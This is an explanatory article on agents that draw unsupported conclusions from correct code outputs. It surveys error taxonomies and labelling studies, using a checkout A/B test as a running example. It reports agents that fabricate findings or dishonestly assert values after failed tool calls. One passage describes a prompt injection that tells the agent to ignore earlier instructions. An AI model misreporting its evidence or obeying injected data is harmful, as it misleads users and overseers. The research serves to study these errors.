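# Misreading tool observations: how language-model agents draw wrong conclusions from correct code outputs

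## What does it mean to misread a correct output?

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. Many agents act by writing short computer programs, usually in Python. People use them to analyse data, test software, work on mathematical problems and carry out parts of scientific studies. An agent makes a misreading, or more formally an observation-interpretation error, when its program is correct, runs without errors and returns the right numbers, but the agent then states or does something that those numbers do not support.

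### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or sometimes the "scaffold"), turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the instructions and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message to the user with no tool request. The model therefore never accesses a file or database directly and reads only the text the harness gives it.

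*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the format in which an agent writes a thought, takes an action and receives an observation. An observation is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as printed output, a table, a plot or an error message. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), every action is a piece of Python code, so the observation is whatever running the code produces.

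Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, have a compact notation for this. Let `x` be the task and `E` the data. At step `i` the agent writes code `u_i`, and the environment runs it on the data and returns an observation:

`o_i = Exec(u_i, E)`

After `n` steps the full record of the run, its trajectory, is `τ = (u_1, o_1, …, u_n, o_n)`, and the agent gives its answer:

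`a = π_θ(x, τ)`

Here `π_θ` is the agent and `θ` is the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. The second formula does not include `E`, so the data reach the answer only through the observations, while `θ` carries everything the model learned beforehand. An agent can have perfect observations and still produce an answer that does not follow from them.

### One experiment, four failed runs

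Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a new checkout page raises sales. It sends 1,000 visitors to the old page and 1,000 to the new one, at random. On the old page 100 people buy something, and on the new page 118 do. An agent gets the data and the question, writes correct code, and the code prints this:

```
group       buyers   visitors   rate
control        100       1000   0.100
new page       118       1000   0.118

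difference (new - control)    0.018
p-value (two-sided)           0.197
95% interval                 -0.009 to 0.045
```

The p-value comes from a standard test of two proportions. If the page made no difference, the best estimate of the common purchase rate is 218 buyers in 2,000 visitors, or 0.109. At that rate, the difference between two groups of 1,000 has a standard error of √(0.109 × 0.891 × 2/1000), or about 0.0139. The observed difference of 0.018 is 1.29 standard errors. Two equally good pages would differ by at least that much, in either direction, in about one experiment in five. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant. With 100 buyers in the control group, the new page would have needed 128 buyers to meet that threshold. The interval, 0.018 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from a small loss to a gain of 4.5 percentage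 points.

The sound conclusion is that the new page sold a little more in this sample, but the sample is too small to distinguish a modest gain from luck. An agent can miss this conclusion in at least four ways.

In one run, the code tries to read a column named "bought", but the file's column is named "purchased". Python stops and prints a traceback, a report of where and why the program failed. This is an execution error, which is an action that fails to run or complete, whether because of a crash, a timeout, a bad argument or a refused permission.

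In another case, the code divides each group's buyers by all 2,000 visitors. It runs without errors and prints rates of 0.050 and 0.059, with a difference of 0.009, half the true one. The agent correctly reads this output as a gain of 0.9 percentage points. The mistake is a method error, because the code, `u_i`, computes the wrong thing for the question.

Now suppose the code prints the correct table, but the agent writes that the experiment has proved the new page raises sales. Everything up to and including the observation `o_i` is correct, and the agent goes wrong between the observation and the answer. This error is a misreading, meaning a conclusion or next action that a correct and available observation does not support. The definition includes next actions because an agent can see the same table and switch every customer to the new page without stating a conclusion. Yao and colleagues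 give an early example from a text-based household game, in which an agent that acted without writing out its thoughts failed to take in that a sink basin held no pepper shaker and kept issuing actions as if one were there.

Last, the agent gets the correct table and reports that returning customers bought 31% more. The code never split visitors into new and returning, so no observation in the run contains such a figure. This is fabrication. (A report of "18% more buyers than the control group" would not be, even though the code never printed 18%, since it follows from 118 and 100.)

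A fabricated finding can be true. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave search agents a tool that returned a refusal instead of results when its index could not answer a question. After four refusals in a row, Search-R1, a small 2025 model trained to search, wrote that it had "found out" that the father of Laertes is Polonius. This is correct in *Hamlet*, but the search had returned nothing, so the agent reported a discovery it had not made.

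Published schemes for labelling agent errors mostly give these cases separate names. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), for example, distinguishes invented tool outputs, misinterpreted ones and system failures. Papers use the word "fabrication" differently, though. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to an agent that reads missing data as zero. Under the definitions above, that is a misreading, because the agent drew its answer from something in the output.

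Companies already use agents on experiments like the shop's. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe an agent at Meta that helps staff retrieve, validate and diagnose A/B test results. They were surprised that the agent's tendency to be helpful threatened statistical validity. Meta leaves the decision to launch with the experimenters.

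### Unsupported does not mean false

A conclusion is a misreading if the observations don't support it, even if it turns out to be true. If the shop repeats its experiment with 200,000 visitors and finds that the new page does sell more, the first agent's claim of proof was still a misreading, because the table it saw didn't prove that.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about actions in *From Evidence to Action*. In their example, an agent must refund a duplicate charge, C2. It looks up a different charge, C1, sees an amount of $49.99 and refunds C2 for $49.99. The amounts happen to match and the refund goes through, but a score based on the final state of the account would not show that the agent had established nothing about C2. Zhang and Li asked an agent which gene identifies a certain cell type in a dataset from which they had deleted that gene, PECAM1. The agent remarked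 that PECAM1 was not in the gene list but answered PECAM1 anyway, and the benchmark marked it correct. Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting". A lapse of attention doesn't easily explain this misreading, since the agent had written down the relevant fact.

### The forms it takes

The checkout experiment, with a few additions, can illustrate the main forms.

| Form | What the output contains | What the agent concludes |
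|---|---|---|
| Wrong row or field | Control 0.100, new page 0.118 | "The new page converted 10.0% of visitors" |
| Wrong comparison or sign | A p-value of 0.197, for a threshold of 0.05 | "The p-value is under the threshold" |
| Wrong unit | A difference of 0.018, as a proportion | "The purchase rate rose by 0.018 percentage points" |
| Truncated output taken as complete | The first 10 of 40 countries, then a cut | "The new page won in every country" |
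| Empty result taken as proof of absence | No rows for refunds under the label "new_page" | "No buyer on the new page wanted a refund" |
| Ignored warning | The table, and a warning that 60 visitors saw both pages | The usual report, without the 60 visitors |
| Inference stronger than the data allow | An interval from -0.009 to 0.045 | "The new page raises sales" |

It would be just as wrong to conclude from the output in the last row that the new page makes no difference, because the interval includes a gain of 4.5 points on a base of 10.

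An agent could pick the wrong row even in a two-line table, and more easily in a long one. *FAMA* (2026), a study of agents built on open-source models, describes agents that extract the wrong entity or value from a large or loosely structured tool response, although the right one was there, and pass it on to later calls. An agent can also compare values wrongly when there is no clutter. In a poker experiment in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), an agent stated its equity (roughly, the share of the pot its hand is worth) as 0.42 and restated a rule that called for a raise above 0.217. It then judged the hand to be of "marginal strength" and let that judgment override the rule. The poker agent made the same mistake as the shop's agent, though its numbers were its own premises rather than values in a printed table.

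The word "available" in the definition matters because harnesses often shorten long outputs before the model sees them. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, read the code of seven agent frameworks and found that one, smolagents, deletes the middle of any observation longer than 20,000 characters. In their own agent, which looks for faults in recordings of a Linux system's activity, the harness had cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results. An agent cannot misread rows it never received. It misreads a shortened output only if it treats the remainder as complete despite some sign of the cut. In Sehgal and colleagues' agent there was always such a sign, because every cut left visibly broken data behind.

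Agents often react sensibly when they can see that an output was cut. *TurnCost* (2026) found that coding agents responded to truncated output by narrowing their query in 76.9% of cases when the cut came with guidance, and in 44.0% when it didn't. But some tools don't show that anything is missing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that some lookups return only the first matching record, and their output looks the same however many others match. An agent that then amends the customer's order has no grounds for assuming that only one customer matched.

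Agents also misread empty results. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The service returned 28,417 records when the job level was written as "vp" and zero when it was written as "vice_president", with the same success code both times. They then ran twelve models through full agent loops against services that, like this one, don't disclose the vocabulary they accept. In 41% of cases the models told the user that nothing existed, and in another 12% they invented a figure. Li and colleagues blame the interface and hold that the model has done nothing wrong, which seems too generous. The agent could not have known the right spelling, but it could have said that the search returned no records, which is a weaker claim than saying that none exist. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal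 for specifying business agents, would have the software tag each piece of evidence as found, empty, failed or stale, so that an agent can never report a database timeout as "zero capacity".

Soft warnings also help little. Chandradevan and colleagues added a line above irrelevant search results saying that the passages might be irrelevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 17.5% of the unanswerable questions in one set with the warning, compared with 15.6% without it.

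### Two neighbouring problems

In all of these cases the tool worked correctly. A tool that returns false data is a different problem. The typical case in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) is a well-formed response with a success status and a wrong number. An agent that repeats the number has read the response correctly. The empty search for "vice_president" is close to the line between misread output and false data, so people can disagree about how to classify it.

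The other related problem is an output that carries hostile instructions. For example, the shop's data file might have a comments column where someone has typed an order to ignore all earlier instructions and approve the new page. If the agent obeys, it has understood the text correctly, and its mistake is to take orders from a data file. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the defences against it have little to do with reading tables correctly.

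### No traceback

When code crashes, Python automatically produces an error message, so the agent learns of the failure at once. Wang and colleagues count this among the advantages of having agents act by writing Python, since an agent can use the messages to debug its own work over several turns. Misreading a correct output produces no error message. The program has finished normally, so the harness records a successful step and the user sees a confident answer based on a real table.

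Sethi and colleagues measured how much such a signal matters in a related setting. They asked for values that only a tool could supply, but the tool never returned a usable one. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value the tool's response could not support or gave a false reason for declining. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and a typical business prompt, no answers were dishonest when the tool's response carried an error status, but 45.3% were when the status read "ok" and the word "REDACTED" replaced the value.

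Experts who reviewed the computational chemistry runs in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) similarly sorted errors into loud ones, which crash the program, and silent ones. On a task about the movement of lithium ions, all five runs of the basic configuration contained silent errors and would have returned plausible but incorrect results. On a copper task, the stronger models made two errors, both loud. A crash at least shows the agent that something needs fixing. Silent errors include method errors as well as misreadings, so these figures don't count misreadings alone, but both are dangerous because no crash reveals them.

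Better tools do not obviously help, because models that use them still fail, but at a different point. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compared two open models, gpt-oss-120b and qwen3-next-80b, with and without the ability to run Python. Given only the raw numbers, the models failed mainly because they had no workable strategy, but when they could run code, they failed more subtly, by misinterpreting its output.

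The loop then compounds the misreading, because whatever the agent writes becomes part of the text that the model reads at the next step. "The new page raises sales" now appears beside the table as if it were a finding. The agent may then draft the announcement, estimate next year's revenue and change the site's settings, and every command can run without an error.

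## How do evaluations tell a misreading from an execution error?

A misreading leaves no traceback, so a human annotator or a judge model has to find it by comparing what the agent wrote with what the tool returned. A judge model is a language model that grades or labels another model's trajectory.

### Five questions

A labeller can sort most failures with five questions, taken in the order in which things happen during a run.

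1. Did the call run? If not, the failure is an execution error.
2. Did it return the data the question needs? If not, the failure is usually a method error.
3. Could the model see the relevant part? If the harness had cut it out without leaving a sign, the agent had nothing to misread.
4. Does the agent's next claim or action conflict with what it saw? If so, the agent misread the output. If it reported a result that appears in no observation, it fabricated one.
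5. Did an earlier mistake lead to this one? If so, this is a cascade error, and the labeller has to go back to the root error, the fresh mistake that started the chain.

A call that runs without error is weak evidence that it returned the right data. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that require real tools such as databases, maps and search engines. One of its examples of a badly formed call searches a MongoDB database for the column "revenue" when the field is named "Revenue_USD". MongoDB doesn't treat an unknown field name as an error, so a search like this can finish normally and return nothing. A labeller who checked only the status code might blame the agent for misreading an empty result, when the problem started with the query.

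Labellers can also have trouble establishing what the model saw, because they may not be looking at the same text. In MCP-Atlas, the judge model that diagnoses failures works from a trace containing summaries of the tools' outputs. If a summary omits the row that the agent relied on, the judge can't directly check whether the agent read it correctly.

Cascades cause a different problem, because the most obvious error in a run may result from a less obvious one. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe a team of agents that needed information from a PDF. The web-browsing agent couldn't access it, so the coordinating agent gave the job to a file-reading agent. That agent downloaded the PDF to one location, then tried to open a nonexistent file with a made-up name in another. The team never recovered. Who&When, an earlier dataset of failed runs, listed the browsing trouble at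 step 3 as the cause. Barke and colleagues blame the made-up file name at step 33, because the agents had already found a way around the browsing trouble.

In the same run, the root error is the wrong name, and the missing file is a cascade error. A labeller who searched the run for error messages would stop at the missing file and record an execution error. Barke and colleagues classify the wrong name as invented information, but "misreading" would fit at least as well if the agent had been able to see where its download went.

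### The miscounted T-shirts

Barke and colleagues give a simpler example from τ-bench, a test in which an agent works as a shop's customer-service assistant and another language model plays the customer. The agent, which ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o, called a product-details tool to find out how many T-shirt options were available. The tool returned a list of variants, each with a field that was true if the variant was available. The agent told the customer that 11 options were available, but the number of variants marked as available was different.

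The call ran, and its output contained everything needed to answer. The list was intact enough for a program to parse it later and count the entries. The agent's number differs from that count, so the agent misread the list. It may have included sold-out variants or lost count, and either mistake counts as a misreading.

The agent had already broken the shop's rules at step 3 by discussing products before checking the customer's identity. That mistake didn't cause the miscount at step 7, because the agent would have given the same wrong number to a customer who had proved their identity. The miscount is therefore a root error, although it isn't the first error in the run.

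### Finding the step automatically

Barke and colleagues built AgentRx, a diagnostic program, to take over some of the work of their human annotators, who spent an average of 20 to 24 minutes on each run and 62.5 hours on the whole set. AgentRx looks for the critical failure, which they define as the first one the agent does not recover from.

AgentRx converts the logs to a common format, and a language model then writes checks for the run. Some checks come from the tools' specifications and the shop's rules, and others from the run so far. Each check has a condition for when it applies and a test, which is either code or a question for a language model. In the T-shirt run, the model wrote a Python function that extracts the number in front of the word "available" from the agent's message, finds the latest product response, counts the variants whose availability field is true and compares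 the two numbers. When a check fails, AgentRx logs it along with the evidence. A judge model, which can overrule a failed check, reads this log with the trajectory and identifies the critical step and the type of error.

With GPT-5 as the judge, the best variants of AgentRx raised the share of τ-bench runs in which the judge identified exactly the right step from 29.9% to 42.7%, and the share in which it identified the right category from 30.8% to 47.0%. On Flash, a Microsoft system for diagnosing cloud incidents, runs have a median of three steps. The judge found the right step in 80.2% of them on its own and in only slightly more, 82.5%, with AgentRx. Compared with an adapted version of the Who&When method, AgentRx improved accuracy at finding the step by 75% on average.

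On τ-bench, a judge given a list of yes/no questions for each category recognised 66.7% of misreadings, and 100% when it was also given the failed checks. These figures come from only eight runs, each judged three times. The same judge mislabelled all 13 runs that failed because the customer's request was too vague. It may have labelled some of those as misreadings, so recognising every real misreading doesn't show that its misreading label is reliable.

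The checks can also mislead the judge. In one Flash run, a database query failed because of a server fault, but most of the logged evidence concerned how the agent had called the database. Counts are also among the easiest things to check. AgentRx would probably need another language model to judge whether "the new page raises sales" goes beyond what an interval from -0.009 to 0.045 supports, and that model could misread the interval too.

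### How four schemes define it

Published schemes for classifying agent errors range from three categories to the 88 in the codebook behind a study called TRAVERSE. Four schemes that show where the disagreements lie each include a category close to misreading. They come from Deshpande and colleagues, Barke and colleagues, Bandi and colleagues, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *AlphaDiana* is a system for comparing agents on problems with checkable answers.

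| Scheme | Closest category | Runs labelled | Labeller | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL (Deshpande and colleagues) | Tool Output Misinterpretation, under reasoning errors | 148 | Four human annotators | Reviewers changed 5.3% to 5.6% of the steps they rechecked |
| AgentRx (Barke and colleagues) | Misinterpretation of Tool Output, one of nine categories | 170 failed runs | Human annotators | Mean kappa of 0.89 among three people, on 30 runs |
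| MCP-Atlas (Bandi and colleagues) | Response misparsing, one of 11 categories | About 6,900 failed runs | A judge model | None reported for these labels |
| AlphaDiana (Zhou and colleagues) | Observation integration, one of 17 labels | 2,857 incorrect attempts | A judge model, GPT-5.6-sol | 88.0% with two humans, on 42 runs and all 17 labels |

Zhou and colleagues require the strictest evidence. An execution error (TE-2) requires a failed call or an error state that ended the run, so a pending job doesn't count. A misreading (TE-3) covers feedback that the agent ignored, misread, contradicted or failed to use. To assign TE-3, the labeller must identify both the observation and the later reasoning or action that is incompatible with it, and a wrong final answer is not enough. This rule matters because a labeller who knows the answer is wrong will be tempted to find a misreading somewhere.

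Barke and colleagues draw the same distinction with yes/no questions. They ask whether the agent had received relevant output by the time it failed, whether it stated or implied something derived from that output, and whether this contradicts the output, leaves out a crucial part of it or contains a clear error of calculation or logic. Their category also includes agents that misunderstand what another agent has passed on. They counted misinterpretation as the critical failure in 20.5% of the τ-bench runs, 33.3% of the Flash runs, 34.1% of the runs by Magentic-One (a general-purpose team of agents) and 33.3% of the runs taken from earlier datasets. In total, it was the critical failure in 52 of the 170 runs, more than any other category.

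Bandi and colleagues classified failures in two ways. While writing the tasks, human reviewers sorted models' failures into errors of tool selection, tool input and interpretation. In an interpretation error, the model had the correct data but misread, misranked or miscalculated it, or ignored a key constraint. For the published results, a judge model assigned each failure one main cause from a list of 11, including "response misparsing", which means reading the wrong row or field of a valid output. In spring 2026, this was the main cause of 7.6% of failures across the 20 models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

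The 7.6% for misparsing is a narrow count. If an agent retrieves the right rows and then averages the wrong column in its answer, the judge should label it "faulty synthesis" (12.0% of failures). Filtering correct records by the wrong condition is a "logical error" (4.1%), and ignoring a condition in the request is a "constraint violation" (1.7%). The reviewers' broader idea of interpretation would include most of these errors. Together, the three categories and misparsing make up 25.4% of failures. Not all of that is misreading, since an agent can also ignore a condition when it writes the query. Still, a broader definition of misreading could roughly triple the 7.6% figure.

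Misreading is also hard to separate from fabrication. Bandi and colleagues give an example of a "hallucinated fact" in which an agent writes 54,000 after a tool has returned a population of 45,000. The number 54,000 appears in no output, but the agent seems to have swapped two digits of the correct figure, so most people would call this a misreading. Barke and colleagues' categories for invented information and misinterpretation overlap in a similar way, because the first includes leaving out relevant information and the second includes considering only part of an output.

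### How far the labellers agree

The agreement figures in the table look comparable, but they measure different things.

Deshpande and colleagues had reviewers recheck 63 runs containing 1,141 logged steps and took the low rate of changes as a sign of high agreement. This measure tends to overstate agreement because only about 29% of the steps in their dataset contain an error, so much of the reviewing was confirming that nothing was wrong. A reviewer who can see the first annotator's label is also more likely to accept it than to choose it independently.

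Barke and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their mean of 0.89 is very high. But the 30 runs came from the same three systems whose failures had shaped the categories, and the annotators had to agree on only one category per run.

Zhou and colleagues set a harder task, with 17 separate yes/no decisions about each run. They drew 60 failed runs and discarded 18, six of them because the answer had been correct after all. On the remaining 42, the two human annotators agreed on 86.8% of 714 decisions. Most of the decisions were "no", however. A kappa of 0.472 implies that two people answering at random, each with their usual frequency of "yes", would have agreed about 75% of the time:

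`κ = (0.868 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.47`

The annotators' agreement was therefore slightly less than halfway between chance and perfect. The judge model agreed with the annotators a little more than they agreed with each other, with average agreement of 88.0% and a kappa of 0.538. It agreed with one of them 91.5% of the time and with the other 84.5%. The judge is therefore about as good as another annotator, but the annotators often disagreed about which errors a run contained. These figures also pool all 17 labels, so agreement on the misreading label could be much higher or lower than the average.

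Judge models did much worse on Deshpande and colleagues' runs, where they had to find every error and its exact location. The best of the eight models tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy for category and location of 18.3% on web research tasks and 5.0% on software tasks. It was better at recognising misinterpreted tool output in particular, with an F1 score of 0.67. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

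### A p-value that the agent read correctly

*Grading the Grader* contains an execution error that is easy to mislabel as a misreading. An agent's code printed p = 0.006 and the agent reported this faithfully, but the code was based on the wrong statistical choice. The case resembles a misreading because the code ran, the agent interpreted the result, and the final claim was unsupported.

The checkout experiment can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the shop's file has four rows for every visitor, one for each page they viewed, and each row records whether the visitor bought something. Code that counts each row as a visitor gives 400 buyers out of 4,000 for the old page and 472 out of 4,000 for the new one. The purchase rates are still 0.100 and 0.118, but with four times as many rows, the standard error halves from 0.0139 to 0.0070 and the p-value falls from 0.197 to about 0.010. The test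 assumes that the rows are independent, but three quarters of them repeat a visitor already counted.

An agent that reads 0.010 as statistically significant has read the output correctly. The mistake is in the code, so it is a method error. The labeller can classify it at the second of the five questions, because the code never returned the data needed for the task.

One way to check is to imagine showing the printed output, without the code, to a careful statistician. If the statistician would draw the same conclusion as the agent, the agent did not misread the output. But suppose the output also includes the line "rows analysed: 8,000" and the agent knows that the experiment had 2,000 visitors. A statistician who knew this would object. In that case the agent has made a method error and also misread the output, because it overlooked visible evidence of the error.

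None of the nine categories in Barke and colleagues' scheme is for method errors. "Invalid Invocation" covers only calls with invalid inputs, and the instructions to the judge explicitly exclude wrong logic from it. The same instructions list "computation errors" as an example of misinterpreting tool output. This presumably refers to an agent's own arithmetic on a result, but a judge could easily put a badly chosen statistical test there too. The count of misreadings would then include some errors that the agent made before it had any output to read.

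### Is it a reasoning error?

Deshpande and colleagues classify misinterpreted outputs as reasoning errors, alongside poor information retrieval, and keep system failures in a separate branch. Bandi and colleagues similarly count misparsing as a "cognitive" failure rather than a tool-call failure, and 63.3% of all the failures they diagnosed were cognitive. Zhou and colleagues instead put misinterpreted outputs under "tool and evidence interaction", in the same family as failed calls and separate from reasoning.

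There is a good case for treating the misreading of a tool's output as a reasoning error, because the model receives that output as more text in its prompt. Misjudging whether 0.197 is below 0.05 is the same mistake whether the number came from Python or from the user. Zhou and colleagues' scheme awkwardly classifies misreading a number in the question as a reasoning error but misreading the same number in a tool's output as TE-3.

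There are practical reasons to label misreadings separately from other reasoning errors. A labeller can show a misreading by comparing two passages of the trajectory, and for the T-shirts a short function was enough. Showing that an agent reasoned badly in general requires knowing what good reasoning would have looked like, which may take an expert if the problem is hard. The remedies also differ, since a clearer table or an automatic recount may prevent a misreading but won't help an agent that has chosen the wrong approach to a proof.

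Misreading is best treated as a kind of reasoning error with its own label. Broad error categories are a poor guide to how often it happens. The 63.3% reported by Bandi and colleagues also includes agents that misunderstood the task (15.1%) or stopped too early (18.7%), and an agent can do either without misreading a tool output.

### One label or several

A run can contain many errors. Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in their 44 Magentic-One runs, including 22 in a single run where the browsing agent repeatedly failed to find arrival times for one date and the coordinating agent then repeatedly tried to get them by email. The 39 τ-bench runs contained only 52 failures. Barke and colleagues give each run one label, for its critical failure, because counting every failure would let a few agents that kept repeating themselves dominate the statistics.

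A developer also needs one label per run to decide what to fix first, but a single label records only one type of error. Suppose the shop's agent fails to ask which of two experiments the user means, analyses the wrong one and then misreads the table. The misreading isn't counted, because the run had already gone wrong.

Shares are also hard to compare between models because each failure counts towards only one main cause. In Bandi and colleagues' results, misparsing was the main cause of failure on about 14 of 1,000 tasks for GPT-5.4 and about 15 for GPT-5.5, yet its share of failures rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. GPT-5.5 failed on fewer tasks overall, 247 against 294. Misparsing's share grew mainly because stopping too early fell from 41.4% of failures to 3.6%. The judge also recorded secondary failures, but the published shares leave them out. It had to pick one of 11 causes as the main one,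 even if none fit well.

Zhou and colleagues allow several labels per run. In their 2,857 incorrect attempts, by three open models from Alibaba, Google and Moonshot, the judge found a reasoning error in 83.2%, repetitive cycles in 67.1% and faulty verification in 57.5%. Because a run can have several labels, these percentages don't show which error made the answer wrong. One error might also be counted more than once. For example, misreading a test result while checking an answer might qualify as "reasoning error", "observation integration" and "faulty verification". Zhou and colleagues tell labellers not to add labels that merely redescribe the same error, but with a kappa of about 0.5, labellers probably don't all apply this rule in the same way.

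The schemes also differ on misreadings that the agent later corrects. Zhou and colleagues count them if the final answer was wrong, while Barke and colleagues count a misreading only if the agent never recovered from it. This may explain why Barke and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Deshpande and colleagues, who say that agents recover from misinterpreted outputs more easily than from failures of an outside service. In Barke and colleagues' data, misinterpretation was the critical failure in 52 runs and system failure in only eight. Both can be right if agents misread outputs so often that even the few misreadings they fail to correct outnumber the system failures.

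## How often is misreading recorded, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Barke and colleagues found that misread tool output was the critical failure in 31% of their failed runs. In a much larger count, the study behind TRAVERSE (September 2026), a collection of agent runs in which human annotators marked where things went wrong, found a share of 1.5% or less. The figures differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things.

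### Nearly 7,000 mistakes

The TRAVERSE researchers gathered 2,518 trajectories from three kinds of work: fixing problems in real software projects, doing tasks in a Linux terminal and analysing biological data. Five models from 2025 did the software and terminal tasks: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2-Instruct. A partly newer group of models, which included GPT-5.5, analysed the biological data.

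Annotators labelled the steps of each run as correct or incorrect. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run had failed and 0.73 on where it had failed. The researchers had defined 88 categories of mistake in ten families. A judge model sorted the 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into these categories and labelled each as a root error or a cascade error. The judge classified only the steps that annotators had marked incorrect, so the count leaves out any misreading they missed.

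| Family | Mistakes | Share of all mistakes | Root errors within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 3,144 | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning and strategy | 1,674 | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning and inference | 749 | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | 479 | 6.9% | 75% |
| Metacognition | 297 | 4.3% | 19% |
| Termination | 189 | 2.7% | 62% |
| Verification and testing | 182 | 2.6% | 43% |
| Perception | 102 | 1.5% | 51% |
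| Memory and context | 86 | 1.2% | 74% |
| Output and formatting | 65 | 0.9% | 68% |

The perception family includes a category called "misread observation", for wrong conclusions drawn from clear output. The family's 102 mistakes also include ignored error messages, ignored warnings, overlooked information, partly read output and a few other categories. The judge used each category at least once, so "misread observation" alone must account for less than 1.5%.

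Action mistakes, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts, are mostly cascade errors. A rough calculation from the table suggests that counting only root errors raises perception's share to only about 1.6%, so this repetition doesn't make misreading look much rarer than it is. The reasoning family's share rises more, from 10.8% to about 16%.

### Misreadings under other names

A judge using this codebook could label the shop agent's claim that the new page raises sales "misread observation". The judge could equally well choose "incorrect inference" or "unjustified leap", both reasoning categories, or "unsupported claim", which belongs to output and formatting. An agent that looks up the number of visitors and later disregards it fits "ignored evidence", another reasoning category. An agent that sees a failed check and believes it passed fits "misjudged result", under verification.

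The perception, reasoning, verification and output families together contain 1,098 mistakes, or 15.8% of the total. Many are not misreadings, because the reasoning family also covers misunderstood goals and the verification family covers agents that never tested their work. The four families contain more than ten times as many mistakes as perception alone. The published counts don't show how many of them a stricter labeller would call misreadings.

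The category "inconsistent report" covers reported results that contradict the agent's own computation or observation. The misreading in the checkout example is very close to this, yet the judge never used the category in 6,967 mistakes. This may be because software and terminal agents mostly deliver a code change or an altered system, so they have fewer occasions to misreport a number than an agent that writes up an experiment. The judge may also have put such cases under "wrong value" or "unsupported claim".

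### What the 1.5% leaves out

The researchers count a thought or action as an error only if it changes the state of the run, is wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point, and contributes to a wrong outcome. A misreading therefore counts only once the agent commits to something because of it. If the agent misreads a log and makes a bad edit five steps later, an annotator may well mark the edit as the error, and the judge would then place it under action or planning.

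Sometimes the annotators couldn't have seen the misreading. OpenHands, one of the four harnesses behind the software and terminal runs, doesn't expose the agent's reasoning, so its trajectories show what the agent did after reading an output but not how the agent interpreted it.

The labels are also shaky at this level of detail. The researchers had a second judge model classify the mistakes, and the two judges, both Gemini models, agreed with a kappa of 0.66 on the family and 0.64 on whether a mistake was root or cascade, but only 0.30 on the exact category. The researchers sensibly avoid drawing conclusions from single categories. The 0.66 covers all ten families together, so agreement on a small one like perception could be much lower.

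The 1.5% is a share of mistakes, and a failed run usually contains several. If each of the 102 perception mistakes had occurred in a different one of the corpus's 1,367 failed runs, about 7.5% of failed runs would contain such a mistake. The true maximum is slightly higher, because the 1,367 include some science runs whose mistakes the count leaves out. The 7.5% is almost the same as the 7.6% that Bandi and colleagues reported for misparsed responses. The match is partly luck, but it shows that much of the difference between two studies can come from the choice of unit.

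The most serious omission is the science runs. Agents that analyse biological data spend much of their time interpreting output, but the researchers classified each of these runs only by its first mistake. The 1.5% therefore applies to 2025 models on software and terminal work, and there is little reason to expect the same rate in data analysis.

### After the first mistake

A misreading does lasting harm only if the agent doesn't correct it. The TRAVERSE researchers identified a first mistake in 1,122 runs. They count an agent as having recovered if it goes on to solve the task, and in 69.5% of these runs it did not. In 38.5% the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning, and in 72.6% it continued without correcting the mistake. All three failures occurred in 13.7% of the runs.

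When agents noticed a mistake, it was usually because the environment had printed an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. A misreading usually leaves nothing visibly broken, so this is the study's most relevant figure, although it covers first mistakes of every kind.

In software tasks, agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks. The researchers credit the environment, because a failing test exposes a faulty fix even when the agent has missed the problem. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of the tasks. Science agents tended to miss their mistakes and fail their tasks, though there were few such runs.

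Noticing a mistake made little difference to whether agents recovered from it. They recovered in about three quarters of software runs whether or not they had noticed, and in terminal runs the rates were 18% with noticing and 16% without. Agents noticed most often in terminal tasks, where recovery was rare anyway, so pooling the domains would make noticing look harmful. The researchers plausibly attribute the difference between domains to the quality of feedback, but mistakes in terminal tasks may also be harder to recover from.

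Mistakes also tend to come in runs. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after an incorrect one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Cascades, in which one mistake leads to another, must explain part of this. Difficult stretches of a task could explain another part, since an agent may make several unrelated mistakes in a row there.

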